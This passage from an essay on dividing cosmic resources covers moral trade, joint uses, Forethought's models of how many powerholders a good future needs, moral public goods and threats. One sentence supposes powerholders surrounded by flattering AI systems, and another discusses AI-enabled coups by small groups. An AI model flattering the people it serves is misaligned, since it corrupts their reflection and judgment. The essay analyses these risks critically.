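The ecologists and welfarists would be making a moral trade, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines in *Moral Trade* (2015) as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In the purest cases, both parties think the world is better for it. Ord imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the global poor and doesn't think animals matter morally. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty, and he agrees to stop eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets something they care about much more.

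Even people who disagree can trade if they both care about a third cause. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Since the two gifts would roughly cancel out, both would rather send the $2,000 to Oxfam. The deal can still make sense if both are somewhat overconfident. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each sees the two gifts together as worth $500 to their cause. They should still switch if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign. If B and C shared a third purpose, they could likewise give it whatever they would have spent competing with each other.

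Sometimes the best deal involves a gamble. Ord describes two people who each plan to spend Sunday afternoon on their own project. They would get much more done together, but neither likes the other's project enough to abandon their own for it. Both could gain by tossing a coin and working together on the winner's project. Similarly, if resources achieve more when pooled, two rivals might both prefer an agreed lottery for sole control to dividing the resources. Ord finds that compensation usually works better than the coin toss. For example, the pair could choose one project, and its owner could redirect some charitable donations to a cause the other prefers.

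Moral trade does not make people glad that others disagree with them. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc, 2025) contrasts it with swapping raspberries for blueberries. Someone who loves blueberries benefits from neighbours who prefer raspberries, since they leave more blueberries, but someone who thinks eating meat is wrong would be best off if everyone agreed, even with nobody left to trade with. Members of B would likewise prefer a universe where everyone shared their values to the best bargain available in this one. Trade therefore weakens the motive to dominate, but removes it only for people like the members of A, who can get everything they want from a bargain.

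Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping his promise to give up meat, and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. Inspections, or a deposit that Paul forfeits if he cheats, can deal with broken promises, but they can't show what he would have done without the deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that superintelligent AI will make contracts fully enforceable and find deals that people now miss. Even then, members of A might pretend to want the distant units kept wild to get more in return for giving them up.

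Many people seem open to moral trade in principle. In two survey experiments before the 2024 US presidential election, Pelc asked roughly 4,300 Americans about deals like Rebecca and Christopher's, between Democrats and Republicans and between people on opposite sides of the abortion debate. Large majorities were willing to make such deals, but support was weaker for the deals over abortion and among people with stronger views. The most common practical worry was whether the other side could be trusted, followed by discomfort at putting a price on beliefs. The deals involved small donations, so the answers are weak evidence about how people would bargain over galaxies. If the people who most want distant galaxies also have the strongest views, they may be the hardest to bring to a deal.

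Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up something they hold sacred tends to make them less willing to compromise. They seem more willing to exchange one sacred thing for another.

### Joint uses and the limit of doubling

When we calculate what a division is worth, we count a unit that goes to one group as lost to the other. But some uses of a unit serve both groups, and MacAskill and Moorhouse call these hybrid goods. The Forethought essay *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* describes two people who each own a galaxy, one who cares about pleasure and one who cares about freedom. The first could make the inhabitants of their galaxy freer with little loss of pleasure, and the second could make the inhabitants of theirs happier with little loss of freedom. Each would then get more of what they want from the two galaxies together.

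If two people with linear values each own one of two galaxies, trade can at most double what each gets. Each starts with half the value of owning both galaxies, and would get the full value only if both galaxies came to serve both people perfectly. For a hundredfold gain, a hundred parties would have to find a single use of resources that was nearly ideal for all hundred value systems, and Forethought doubts that one would exist in most cases. It expects larger gains from moral public goods, which many people each value a little.

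When the starting shares are unequal, the limit applies to the groups' total score. However two linear groups divide the resources, their scores add up to 1, and perfect joint use would raise the total to 2. Joint use is therefore an improvement only if it gives the groups scores that add up to more than 1. If the larger group already has three quarters of the units, it will reject any joint use that gives it less than three quarters of the units' full value, unless the other group adds something to the offer.

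Using resources in ways that serve both sides can change the terms of a bargain as well as its total value. Tomasik imagines one power that wants only paperclips and another, half as strong, that wants only staples. Neither has any reason to prefer a two-to-one division to a gamble at the same odds. Then someone designs a staple with room for a paperclip inside. The staple-makers can now offer to put paperclips in their staples in return for more than a third of the resources, and both sides can end up with more of what they want.

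Similar values do not make joint uses easier to find, as Annie and Bob's rival deities show. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a "narcissism of small differences". People who care about the same part of the world all want to control it, while those who care about different parts can leave each other alone or swap. In another of Tomasik's examples, a group that wants to run happy simulated minds needs stars for energy, and a group that wants paperclips needs planets with iron and carbon. These groups can trade planets for stars, but a paperclip-maker and a staple-maker would both want the iron.

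Having similar values does help if value declines gradually as the world moves away from a group's ideal. Carlsmith's two utilitarians, who differ slightly about happiness, could then share a galaxy and both be fairly content.

### Scores for the three groups

Suppose a judge thinks A, B and C are equally likely to have the right values, and scores each group's satisfaction from 0 to 1. This time the groups can trade. A gives up its claim to everything except its one nearby unit, in return for a guarantee that nobody will take that unit. B and C split the other 99 units three to one, in proportion to their power, so B gets 74.25 and C gets 24.75.

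| Outcome | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rules and leaves 99 units empty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| B rules and takes everything | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| B rules but spares A's unit | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.66 |
| C rules but spares A's unit | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Compromise: B and C divide 99 units | 1 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Compromise: B and C use 99 units jointly | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

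In the last row, B and C have found joint uses, such as sanctuaries full of flourishing worshippers, that give each of them 90% of the value of having all 99 units.

Leaving A its unit doubles the average score and takes 1% of the resources from the ruler. Dividing the remaining 99 units doesn't change the average, because each unit that passes from B to C lowers B's score by 0.01 and raises C's by the same amount. Compromise does better than domination only by satisfying the groups that are easy to satisfy, which a slightly generous ruler can also do, and by finding uses of resources that serve several groups at once.

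Division and B's rule tie only if the judge thinks B and C are equally likely to be right. A judge who gives A a third of their confidence, B a half and C a sixth would score B's rule at 0.83, C's rule at 0.50 and division at 0.75, assuming that both rulers spare A. This judge would choose B as ruler if they could. If a contest decided who ruled, and B had three chances in four of winning, domination would have an expected value of (0.75 × 0.83) + (0.25 × 0.50) = 0.75, the same as division. Division does avoid the worst results. If C is right, B's rule loses everything of value in the 99 units, while division saves a quarter of it. That will appeal to a judge who dislikes moral risk, but expected value doesn't include any extra benefit for reducing risk.

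The 90% figure for joint uses is on the high side if linear views clash as often as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. If joint uses gave each group only 60%, B would rather keep its 74 units than use everything jointly. The two groups could still use about 62 units jointly and leave the other 37 to B. B would be no worse off than under division, C's score would rise from 0.25 to 0.37, and the average would be 0.70.

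The result also depends on A's members staying easy to satisfy. If they came to want unlimited distant units too, a 60:30:10 division would give scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The average would be 0.33, no better than rule by any one group. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this possibility seriously, because as people get richer, they satisfy their limited wants and spend the rest of their money on wants that have no limit. These needn't be moral wants. Someone might want ever more blissful copies of themselves, more shrines to their own image, or galaxies to own as collector's items. Great wealth also doesn't seem to have made people very altruistic so far. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

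How much people gain from a bargain therefore depends on when they make it. If they bargain while their limited wants are still unmet, a modest guarantee might give them most of what they want. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants may be linear in resources, and there may be little left to trade.

### Bounded and linear views without threats

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask a similar question about a wider range of moral views. Suppose a given view is correct, and a minority of people hold it and act on it. Would bargaining lead to a "mostly great" future, one that achieves most of the value available? They classify views by whether there is a limit to how good things can get, whether bad things weigh much more heavily than good ones, and whether the two are added together or counted separately.

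Threats affect the answer on most of these views. If nobody can carry out threats that destroy value, compromise falls short only on linear views. Supporters of a bounded view can get the little they need through trade, even with people who don't share their view. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that society should aim to set aside a small fraction of resources for views that are easy to satisfy, because that would be enough for a near-best future on many of them.

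If the correct view is linear, a mostly great future is still plausible, provided that view is unusually compatible with the others people hold. Otherwise, its supporters get roughly the share they can claim against other linear groups. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a rough guess at that share. If one person in *N* has altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, altruists might make up about 10/*N* of everyone with linear preferences, or 1% if *N* is 1,000. If they all held the correct view and the linear groups divided nearly all the resources equally per person, the future would be worth about 0.01. A dictator drawn at random from the whole population would have a one in 1,000 chance of holding the correct view, for an expected value of about 0.001. Compromise is ten times better here because people with bounded values give up claims they don't need, but it still loses 99% of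 the value.

### Giving near resources to ordinary values

*Stratified Utopia*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2025, develops a more elaborate version of MacAskill and Moorhouse's picture of a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way with utilitarians in the galaxies beyond. It divides values into mundane and exotic. Mundane values include raising children, winning the admiration of friends and going to parties at the weekend. People can satisfy them with modest resources near Earth in the near future. Exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, have no natural limit, and people who hold them care much less about where or when anything happens. *Stratified Utopia* therefore proposes giving nearby space to mundane values and distant space to exotic ones.

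The result is a set of shells around the Earth. The innermost contains a world much like the present one, but without factory farming or extreme poverty. Shells further out contain people who live for centuries, then people with mechanical bodies, then minds in simulated worlds. The outermost shells contain whatever is best according to the most idealised values, and may have no conscious beings in them.

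In the author's example, one side values nearby resources a hundred times as much as distant ones, the other does the reverse, and both value resources linearly. If each starts with half of both kinds, each has 50.5 out of a possible 101. If each instead takes all of the kind it values more, each has 100. Both sides get almost the full doubling available to two linear parties because they want different things, even without any joint uses of resources.

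The author considers this future desirable but unlikely. It requires four things:

- Resources go to those who value them most (75% likely, in the author's estimate).
- Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when people divide the resources (50%).
- People with these values still want different resources at that time (45%).
- The arrangement lasts (30%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, though the author says that further thought could easily change the estimate. Compromise is not one of the conditions. The author thinks the shells could result from a market, a war, a negotiation, an AI that followed humanity's extrapolated wishes, or an autocrat who held both kinds of values and gave them similar weight.

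The case for dividing space this way is that each side gets about 99% of what it wants, and nobody has to lose something they love. The author prefers it to dividing time, which would give ordinary life the first million years and exotic values everything afterwards. Under that plan, someone's descendants would eventually have to hand over the Earth.

One reader objected that the author had started from an attractive future and worked backwards to reasons for expecting it, and the author accepted this criticism. The same reader expected a real war over values to end with the winner taking everything. The shells also don't settle the hardest division, because "exotic" covers both B's minds and C's sanctuaries. In the three-group example, the scheme achieves an average of 0.66 and leaves B and C to argue over everything beyond A's unit. The author also raises the worry that people with mundane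 values may start to compete for distant space. They might tell their AI systems to make as much money as possible, or want to own more than their neighbours. The author doubts that status would cause much trouble, because people today show off expensive possessions rather than heavy ones, and scarce property near Earth would be expensive.

Some people's ideals also can't coexist in the same place. The reader's example was one person who sees wild nature as full of suffering and another who would find life in an AI-managed environment a kind of torture. The author replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about scale, so distant galaxies would matter to them far more than the Earth. That doesn't help with someone who cares only about suffering on Earth, and the author admitted to having no good solution for such cases, though they seem rare. Disputes over sacred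 places are more common. For example, some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, while others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were demolished to make room for it.

The author would also put "firewalls" between the shells, so that people near Earth would not know what lay further out and ordinary life would not seem trivial to them. By most standards of welfare, their lives would be worse than those of people further out. To make up for this, the author suggests moving them outward when they die, if they would agree to it on reflection. But people who don't know that the other shells exist cannot accept or reject the terms of the division, so it is hard to call the arrangement a compromise for them.

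## Estimating how widely power should be spread

MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guessed that compromise among the whole population would do ten times better than a dictator drawn at random. Many realistic concentrations of power fall between these two cases, such as rule by the staff of one company, the richest owners of capital or the citizens of a single country. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates how many powerholders a near-best future needs. Its models suggest between 10,000 and a million, if the powerholders differ from each other about as much as randomly chosen people do. With eight billion people alive, that is between one person in 800,000 and one in 8,000.

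### Rare people with the right values

Forethought assumes that the correct moral view is linear and starts with three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" hold the correct view and want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse flourishing beings. "Rivals" also want unlimited resources, but for something incompatible, such as untouched space or copies of themselves. "Easygoers" have values with diminishing returns and care mainly about space near home. When space is auctioned, the easygoers bid up prices in and around the Milky Way, and the other two kinds divide everything further out. If each bodhisattva is as rich as each rival, a future with *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals is worth *B*/(*B* + *R*).

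Suppose each of *N* powerholders has a probability *p* of being a bodhisattva and *q* of being a rival, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are easygoers is (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*, and the future is then worth roughly 0. Otherwise somebody wants the distant resources, and each person who wants them has a probability *p*/(*p* + *q*) of being a bodhisattva. The bodhisattvas' expected share is therefore *p*/(*p* + *q*), however many people are bidding. Multiplying that share by the chance that anyone bids gives the expected value:

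[1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*] × *p*/(*p* + *q*)

The middle column of this table shows the results when bodhisattvas and rivals each make up 1 in 10,000 people. The last column adds a fourth kind of powerholder, explained below.

| Powerholders | Expected value | With destroyers at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
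| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

On average, 1 in 10,000 members of a group are bodhisattvas, whatever the group's size. Size still matters because a larger group is more likely to include at least one, and a bodhisattva among easygoers can obtain nearly all the distant resources with only a tiny share of the power. A single ruler chosen at random would also put everything to the best use if they were a bodhisattva, but the chance of that is only 1 in 10,000.

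In the formula, one random ruler is worth *p* and a very large group is worth *p*/(*p* + *q*), so spreading power can multiply the value by at most 1/(*p* + *q*). That limit is 5,000 with the rates in the table, and it would be about ten if one person in ten were a rival. If there were no easygoers, it would be one, and sharing power would be no better than choosing a dictator at random, as it was for group C.

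The same arithmetic works for anyone with a rare linear view, whether or not the bodhisattvas are right, with *p* as the frequency of that view and *q* as the frequency of the views that compete with it. John (2025) makes a related case for giving everybody a say, because whatever you value, however odd, would then have some place in the long-run future, and a wrong moral theory would be less likely to determine everything. If the correct view is bounded, the case for spreading power widely is stronger, because one bodhisattva could get enough even with rivals present. The expected value would then be the chance that the group contains at least one bodhisattva, which is 0.63 for 10,000 powerholders and almost 1 for 100,000.

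The auction is the weak point. If the easygoers voted to keep distant space wild, as group A might, the future would be worth nearly nothing by the bodhisattvas' standards, however many powerholders there were. The easygoers would also become rivals if their wants became unlimited as they grew richer.

### Adding people who would destroy everything

Forethought calls its fourth type of powerholder a "destroyer", and sets the value of the future at 0 if the group contains even one. A destroyer might start a wasteful race to colonise space because they value fast expansion for its own sake. They might also trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything it reached. Someone who didn't want that outcome might still threaten it to extract concessions, and then have to carry out the threat.

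If each powerholder has a probability *d* of being a destroyer, the expected value becomes:

[(1 − *d*)^*N* − (1 − *p* − *q* − *d*)^*N*] × *p*/(*p* + *q*)

The first term in the brackets is the chance that the group contains no destroyer, and the second is the chance that it contains only easygoers. While the group is small, it probably has no bodhisattva and its future is worth little, so a new member could add a lot of value and has little to ruin. Once the group probably has a bodhisattva, each new member puts a valuable future at risk.

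With destroyers at 1 in a million and the other rates as before, the best number of powerholders is about 26,500, and the expected value is 0.48. The best number changes far less than *d* does. It is about 5,500 if 1 person in 10,000 is a destroyer and about 49,500 if 1 in 100 million is. But a higher rate greatly lowers the expected value. At 1 in 10,000, even the best group size yields only 0.19, and a group of 100,000 yields almost nothing.

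In this model, only the destroyer term can make a larger group worse. Without it, the expected value levels off as the group grows, so a range that ends at a million means that more people would add little, but gives no reason to exclude them. With it, if one person in a million is a destroyer, sharing power among eight billion people would be hopeless because about 8,000 of them would be destroyers. Any group larger than about 8.5 million would do worse than one random dictator.

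The answer therefore depends heavily on whether one person could destroy so much. Forethought thinks this rather unlikely, because the other powerholders would probably see the danger coming and could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment not to cause such destruction. If the chance that one person could do it is 10%, power shared among everyone is still worth about 0.45, compared with just under 0.50 for the group of 26,500. At that probability, the danger of many people having the technology is a reason for precautions but only a weak reason for oligarchy.

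### Guessing the rates

Nobody knows how common bodhisattvas are. Forethought estimates their share of the population by multiplying three guesses. It guesses that 0.1–50% of people are committed strongly enough to use most of their resources to do the most good they can, by their own standards, that 10–50% of those people would reflect in the right way, and that 1–100% of that group start from the right moral intuitions. The product ranges from 1 person in a million to 1 in 4. Forethought expects rivals to be roughly as common, give or take a few factors of ten, because both kinds of people care about distant galaxies and have a use for vast resources.

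Uncertainty this wide changes the shape of the results. In a simplified version of Forethought's calculation, bodhisattvas and rivals are equally common, and their rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 100, and so on down to 1 in a million. Forethought's "wild guess" for the rate of destroyers is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, and in the simplified version each power of ten in that range is also equally likely.

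| Powerholders | No destroyers | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 | 0.22 |

Without destroyers, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders, up to a million, adds about 0.07 or 0.08. Going from one ruler to ten therefore does about as much good as going from 100,000 to a million. With destroyers, the best of these numbers of powerholders is 10,000, which matches Forethought's result.

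A single ruler also looks much better here than in the first table, at 0.02 instead of 0.0001. Nearly all of that 0.02 comes from the possibility that one person in ten has the right values, which would give a random ruler a one-in-ten chance of having them. A million powerholders are still about 26 times better than one, but the 5,000-fold advantage in the first table depends on a precise guess about the share of people with the right values, and that share could be almost anything.

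The case weakens further if rivals are much more common than bodhisattvas. The value then levels off at a lower point, once the group is large enough to include a rival. Forethought thinks a few motivated bodhisattvas would not add much if more than a tenth of powerholders were rivals.

### Arguing with equals

Both tables assume that each person's values develop independently, but powerholders may also change each other's minds. A person who has seized sole control may be surrounded by people who depend on them completely and won't argue hard for views the ruler doesn't already hold. A small group with one ideology may have the same problem. Forethought thinks equals who disagree would reflect better, and that most of this benefit comes from going from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred. Adding a second faction with a different ideology could have a similar effect. The benefit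 depends on powerholders spending time with each other, and each of them could instead surround themselves with admirers and flattering AI systems.

Larger groups of powerholders are also more likely to include an advocate for a rare value system. Perhaps most people who reflect come to care mainly about conscious experience, and only a small sect has noticed an entirely different kind of good that others would want to pursue if they knew of it. A powerholder from that sect could develop the strongest version of the view and try to persuade the rest. Someone without power could try too, but might lack access to the most capable AI systems or fear offending the people they depend on.

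Forethought expects this benefit to run out at around 10,000 powerholders, because a group that size probably includes a "superreflector", someone who would have AI systems make the best case for every known human value system and invent millions of new ones. Forethought guesses that between 1 person in 10 and 1 in 10,000 would do this. At the optimistic end of that range, even a sole ruler would have a 10% chance of searching this thoroughly. After someone finds an insight, other powerholders still have to care about it once they hear the argument, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts about convergence are a reason to think this less likely.

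### Ruling groups are more alike than random people

The most serious weakness of these estimates is that people who take power together are rarely a random sample. They may have worked in the same laboratory, served in the same administration or come from the same social class. If 1,000 officials fall into ten factions, and everyone in a faction has identical values, they count as ten powerholders. If bodhisattvas and rivals are each 1 in 10,000, the expected value of the officials' rule is then about 0.001, compared with 0.09 for 1,000 people chosen at random. Shared values also make a destroyer less likely, but this matters little when the group's future is probably worth close to nothing anyway.

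Forethought thinks this problem is worst when power ends up with a small group, and less serious when it ends up with a broad class such as the owners of capital. It concludes that preventing coups by small groups using AI is especially important, compared with preventing more diffuse forms of concentration such as rising wealth inequality. The logarithmic pattern supports this. A fall from a million powerholders to 100,000 is about as bad as a fall from ten to one, but a coup could cause several of these tenfold falls at once, and the few people left in power would probably resemble each other.

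The range of 10,000 to a million also leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power, the illegitimacy of many ways of getting it, and the kind of person who tends to gain it. Forethought expects all of these to favour spreading power more widely, and its best guess for the true optimum is above the range. It also warns that the figures are very sensitive to its guesses.

### Goods that everyone values a little

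If most people were rivals, each wanting unlimited amounts of something nobody else wanted, the auction would do little good. They might still agree to pay for something they all care about slightly. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, though none of them values it enough to pay for it alone. Relieving distant poverty and ending factory farming are possible examples. Forethought notes that the economist Milton Friedman described the idea in 1962. Poverty distressed him, and he benefited equally from its relief whoever paid, so people might all be willing to give if everyone else did.

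In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor apply this to distant galaxies. They imagine a million people who own one galaxy each. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", their name for whatever best satisfies the values that everyone shares. Each person's satisfaction is

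*u* = *x* + *m* × *y*

where *x* is what they spend on their private good, *y* is what everyone together spends on the shared good, and *m* is how much they value a unit of the shared good compared with a unit of the private one. If *N* people each have one unit, keeping it gives each of them 1. If they all pay for the shared good instead, *y* equals *N* and each gets *m* × *N*. They gain as soon as *N* is larger than 1/*m*, and break even when the two are equal. With a million people and an *m* of one thousandth, each gets 1,000 instead of 1.

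This is far more than the doubling that two linear parties can get from trade, because each person starts with only a millionth of the resources but benefits from what all of them spend.

The deal is also better than a fair lottery to choose a dictator, which gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of owning a million galaxies, for an expected value of 1. But someone sure of becoming dictator would do better than under the deal, getting 1,000,000 by filling every galaxy with copies of themselves. More generally, a person prefers to gamble on sole rule if their chance of winning exceeds *m*, which here is one in a thousand. Almost everybody should therefore prefer the deal, except the people best placed to seize power.

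A second example from Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor includes ordinary needs. It has ten billion people and $100 trillion. The people get sharply diminishing returns from basics such as food and shelter, and value a dollar spent on simulations of themselves five billion times as much as one spent on the shared good.

| Who decides | Basics | Private simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
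| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When everyone acts together, the shared good receives ten billion dollars for each dollar a person gives up. That makes the dollar worth twice as much to them as spending it on simulations. With four billion people instead of ten billion, it would be worth only four fifths as much, and they would spend nothing on the shared good. People with linear preferences spend either nothing or everything on it.

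How many people a society needs therefore depends on how weak its members' shared concerns are. Forethought finds it quite plausible that people will value private goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will reach a few billion. The later essay on moral diversity spreads its guess for *m* evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between one and one in a million. This is another reason its range goes up to a million powerholders. The essay treats a much smaller *m* as unlikely, because a preference that weak may be impossible to distinguish from no preference. People might also find a better deal with a smaller group.

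Smaller deals can draw money away from the goods with the widest appeal. Suppose a tenth of those ten billion people belong to one nation, and value a unit of national benefit at a hundredth of a unit of private good and a unit of consensium at a ten-thousandth. If the billion compatriots each give up one unit of private good for national benefit, each of them gains the equivalent of 10 million units. If all ten billion people do the same for consensium, each compatriot gains the equivalent of only 1 million, so the nationalists would choose the national deal.

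Once the group is large enough, people spend everything on the shared good whether they care about it a lot or a little, so the outcome depends heavily on what that good is. They might agree on harsh punishment for wrongdoers, or on leaving vast regions of space as nature reserves, which Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor count as worthless. In that case the deal could turn out worse than if everyone had spent their resources on private indulgence.

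### Free-riding and the case for taxes

Each person in the million-galaxy example would do best by free-riding, which means keeping their own galaxy while the other 999,999 people contribute theirs. They would get almost the full 1,000 from the shared good plus 1 from their own galaxy, for a total of about 1,001. Everyone has the same incentive, so without a way to enforce the deal, they all keep their galaxies and get 1 each.

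Social pressure can prevent free riding in small communities, as Friedman noted, but Forethought doubts that it works beyond a few hundred or a few thousand people. An alternative is an assurance contract, in which people promise to pay only if enough others do. One stubborn or confused person can block a contract that requires everyone to sign, but if it requires only 90%, each person can hope that the others will reach the threshold without them.

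Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor modelled a contract of the second kind, which people sign or refuse without knowing what the others have done. With 1,000 people who value the shared good at a hundredth of their private good, the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it at a hundred-thousandth, the contract almost never succeeds, although each signatory would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900. They found similar problems with several other voluntary schemes, but spent less time on schemes with repeated rounds, in which people can see who paid in earlier rounds.

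Better technology may not help, because someone who expected such a contract might alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared good. They would then have no reason to sign, so the organisers would leave them out and others would fund the good. If everyone did this, nobody would fund it. The organisers could promise in advance to demand payment from anyone who had ever cared about the good, but people might race to alter themselves before the promise was made.

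For these reasons the three authors favour spreading power widely, with a government that can tax people and spend the money on shared goods they vote for. They warn against giving individuals total control of their own resources, and against having millions of independent states that nobody can force to contribute. Their argument supports compromise under a common authority. Simply dividing up the galaxies without one would leave shared goods with as little money as a dictatorship would.

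Taxation also has drawbacks. It takes money from people who don't value the good, and a minority may pay for the majority's shared goods while the shared goods it values get no funding. A government able to tax distant galaxies would also have to be very powerful, which again raises Bostrom's worry about what happens if a single central authority goes bad.

### Preferences for which the result fails

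The analysis so far assumes that people value both goods linearly. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor checked other kinds of preference and found that acting together never reduced spending on shared goods, but spreading power sometimes did.

If people get diminishing returns from private goods, a dictator soon has enough of them and starts spending on other things, while many separate people each still have unmet private wants. Suppose each person's satisfaction grows with the square root of spending on their private good and on a shared good, and they weight the two equally. A dictator then spends half of all resources on the shared good. Ninety-nine people spend 1% on it if they act separately and 99% if they act together. For anyone who wants shared goods, spreading power without a means of coordination is therefore worse in this example than leaving it with one person.

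In other cases, a dictator spends more on the shared good than even people who coordinate. Suppose each person wants exactly one unit of resources for themselves and values a unit spent on the shared good a thousandth as much. With 1,000 units in all, a dictator takes one and spends 999 on the shared good. A hundred people who coordinate take one each and spend 900, because if they all gave up their private units, each would gain only a tenth as much from the shared good as they lost. This seems a minor problem for the far future, when such private needs would take up a tiny part of the available resources.

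Present-day behaviour poses a bigger difficulty. When people learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought, they rarely give a much larger part of their income. They seem to set aside a fixed share for moral causes, however much good the money does. If that continues, a dictator who gives 5% of the world's wealth will provide as much as ten billion people who each give 5% of their part of it, and neither wider power nor better coordination will change the total. Forethought expects linear wants to dominate once people are extremely rich, but nobody has been that rich yet, and present-day giving counts against the prediction.

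The argument also works only if people's values partly overlap. People with identical values would fund shared goods without a deal, while people with no values in common would have no shared goods to fund.

### A dictator with counterparts elsewhere

Some decision theorists think a choice can be worth making for what it indicates about other people's choices, as well as for what it causes. If the universe is large enough, it may contain huge numbers of beings who make decisions much as a dictator on Earth does. If the dictator uses a galaxy to make copies of themselves, that is evidence that those beings are satisfying private wants that the dictator doesn't value, whereas using it for a shared good is evidence that they are producing shared goods, which the dictator does value. With enough such beings, even a selfish dictator would do better by their own standards to produce shared goods.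 They couldn't free-ride, because holding back would be evidence that the others were holding back too. This would remove much of the advantage that shared goods give to compromise, but only if the dictator accepts the theory and believes that these beings exist. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor disagree among themselves about how large the effect would be, because they disagree about how often beings who decide alike would have different private wants.

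## Counting the losses from threats and conflict

In the models of trade and shared goods, the worst outcome for a group is that somebody else gets a unit of resources, which is then worth nothing to that group. But groups that share power can create things that others think are far worse than nothing, and may do so deliberately to get their way. They can waste resources by racing or fighting each other, and may fail to stop one of their members from destroying everything. Each of these dangers is a reason to consider domination, even by a ruler with the wrong values.

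### Trades and threats

Either party can refuse a trade and be no worse off than if the other had never made an offer, but a threat takes that option away. In Forethought's essay on convergence and compromise, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe Alice, who doesn't care about animals, and Bob, who cares about them a great deal. Alice commits to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he doesn't value. Whether he refuses and the animals suffer or he gives in and loses the resources, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

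Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob likes, or to stop providing it. Forethought is less worried about this, because threatening to cause harm usually gives more leverage for the same resources.

A successful threat moves resources from the victim to whoever made it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. That would make compromise about as bad for them as domination by someone else, but no worse, since a dominated group may have nothing anyway.

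Threats that people carry out are more dangerous, because they fill part of the universe with things the victim hates. Alice would rather not carry hers out, since doing so would use up resources and by then would gain her nothing. She might still have to if she misjudged Bob, or if she had committed herself to punishing a refusal and he had committed himself to refusing. There is little public research on how often this would happen, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied it closely.

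### How much bad things count

Suppose people use a share *t* of all resources to carry out threats and put the rest to the best possible use. If a unit spent on bad things does *w* times as much harm as a unit spent well does good, the future is worth

(1 − *t*) − *w* × *t*

| Weight of bads (*w*) | 0.1% of resources on threats | 1% of resources on threats | Share that cancels all the good |
|---|---|---|---|
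| 1 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.89 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.90 | −0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −9 | −99 | 0.01% |

If goods and bads have equal weight, spending 1% of resources on threats lowers the future's value by only two percentage points. If bads weigh 100 times as much, the same 1% outweighs everything good in the other 99%, making the future slightly worse than extinction.

Common moral views can support a high weight. Many people think that preventing agony matters more than creating an equal amount of joy. Even someone who weighs the two equally might find that extreme suffering takes far fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for it.

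Compromise is more fragile than the table suggests, because a realistic compromise would not put most resources to their best use. In the earlier estimate for one altruist in 1,000 people, compromise was worth about 0.01 and a randomly chosen dictator about 0.001. With equal weights, threats that used 0.9% of resources would wipe out compromise's advantage. With a weight of 100, about 0.009% would be enough.

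This comparison assumes that the dictator creates nothing bad. If one dictator in 100 spent 1% of all resources on cruelty, the expected share would be 10 parts in 100,000, slightly more than the nine parts in 100,000 that would wipe out the advantage of compromise.

### Adding goods and bads together or separately

On views that put a ceiling on value, the result also depends on when the ceiling applies. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* distinguishes two methods. The joint method subtracts all the bads from all the goods and then applies the ceiling to the difference. The separate method applies one limit to the goods and another to the bads, and then combines the two totals.

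For example, suppose the first unit of good gets halfway to the ceiling, the second covers half of the remaining distance, and so on. Bads follow the same pattern in the other direction. One future has ten units of good and one of bad, and another has five units of good and no bad. The joint method scores the first at 0.998, because it counts as nine units of good, and the second at 0.969. The separate method scores the first at 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499, so it ranks the second future higher.

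MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether trade would lead to a mostly great future if people used a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats.

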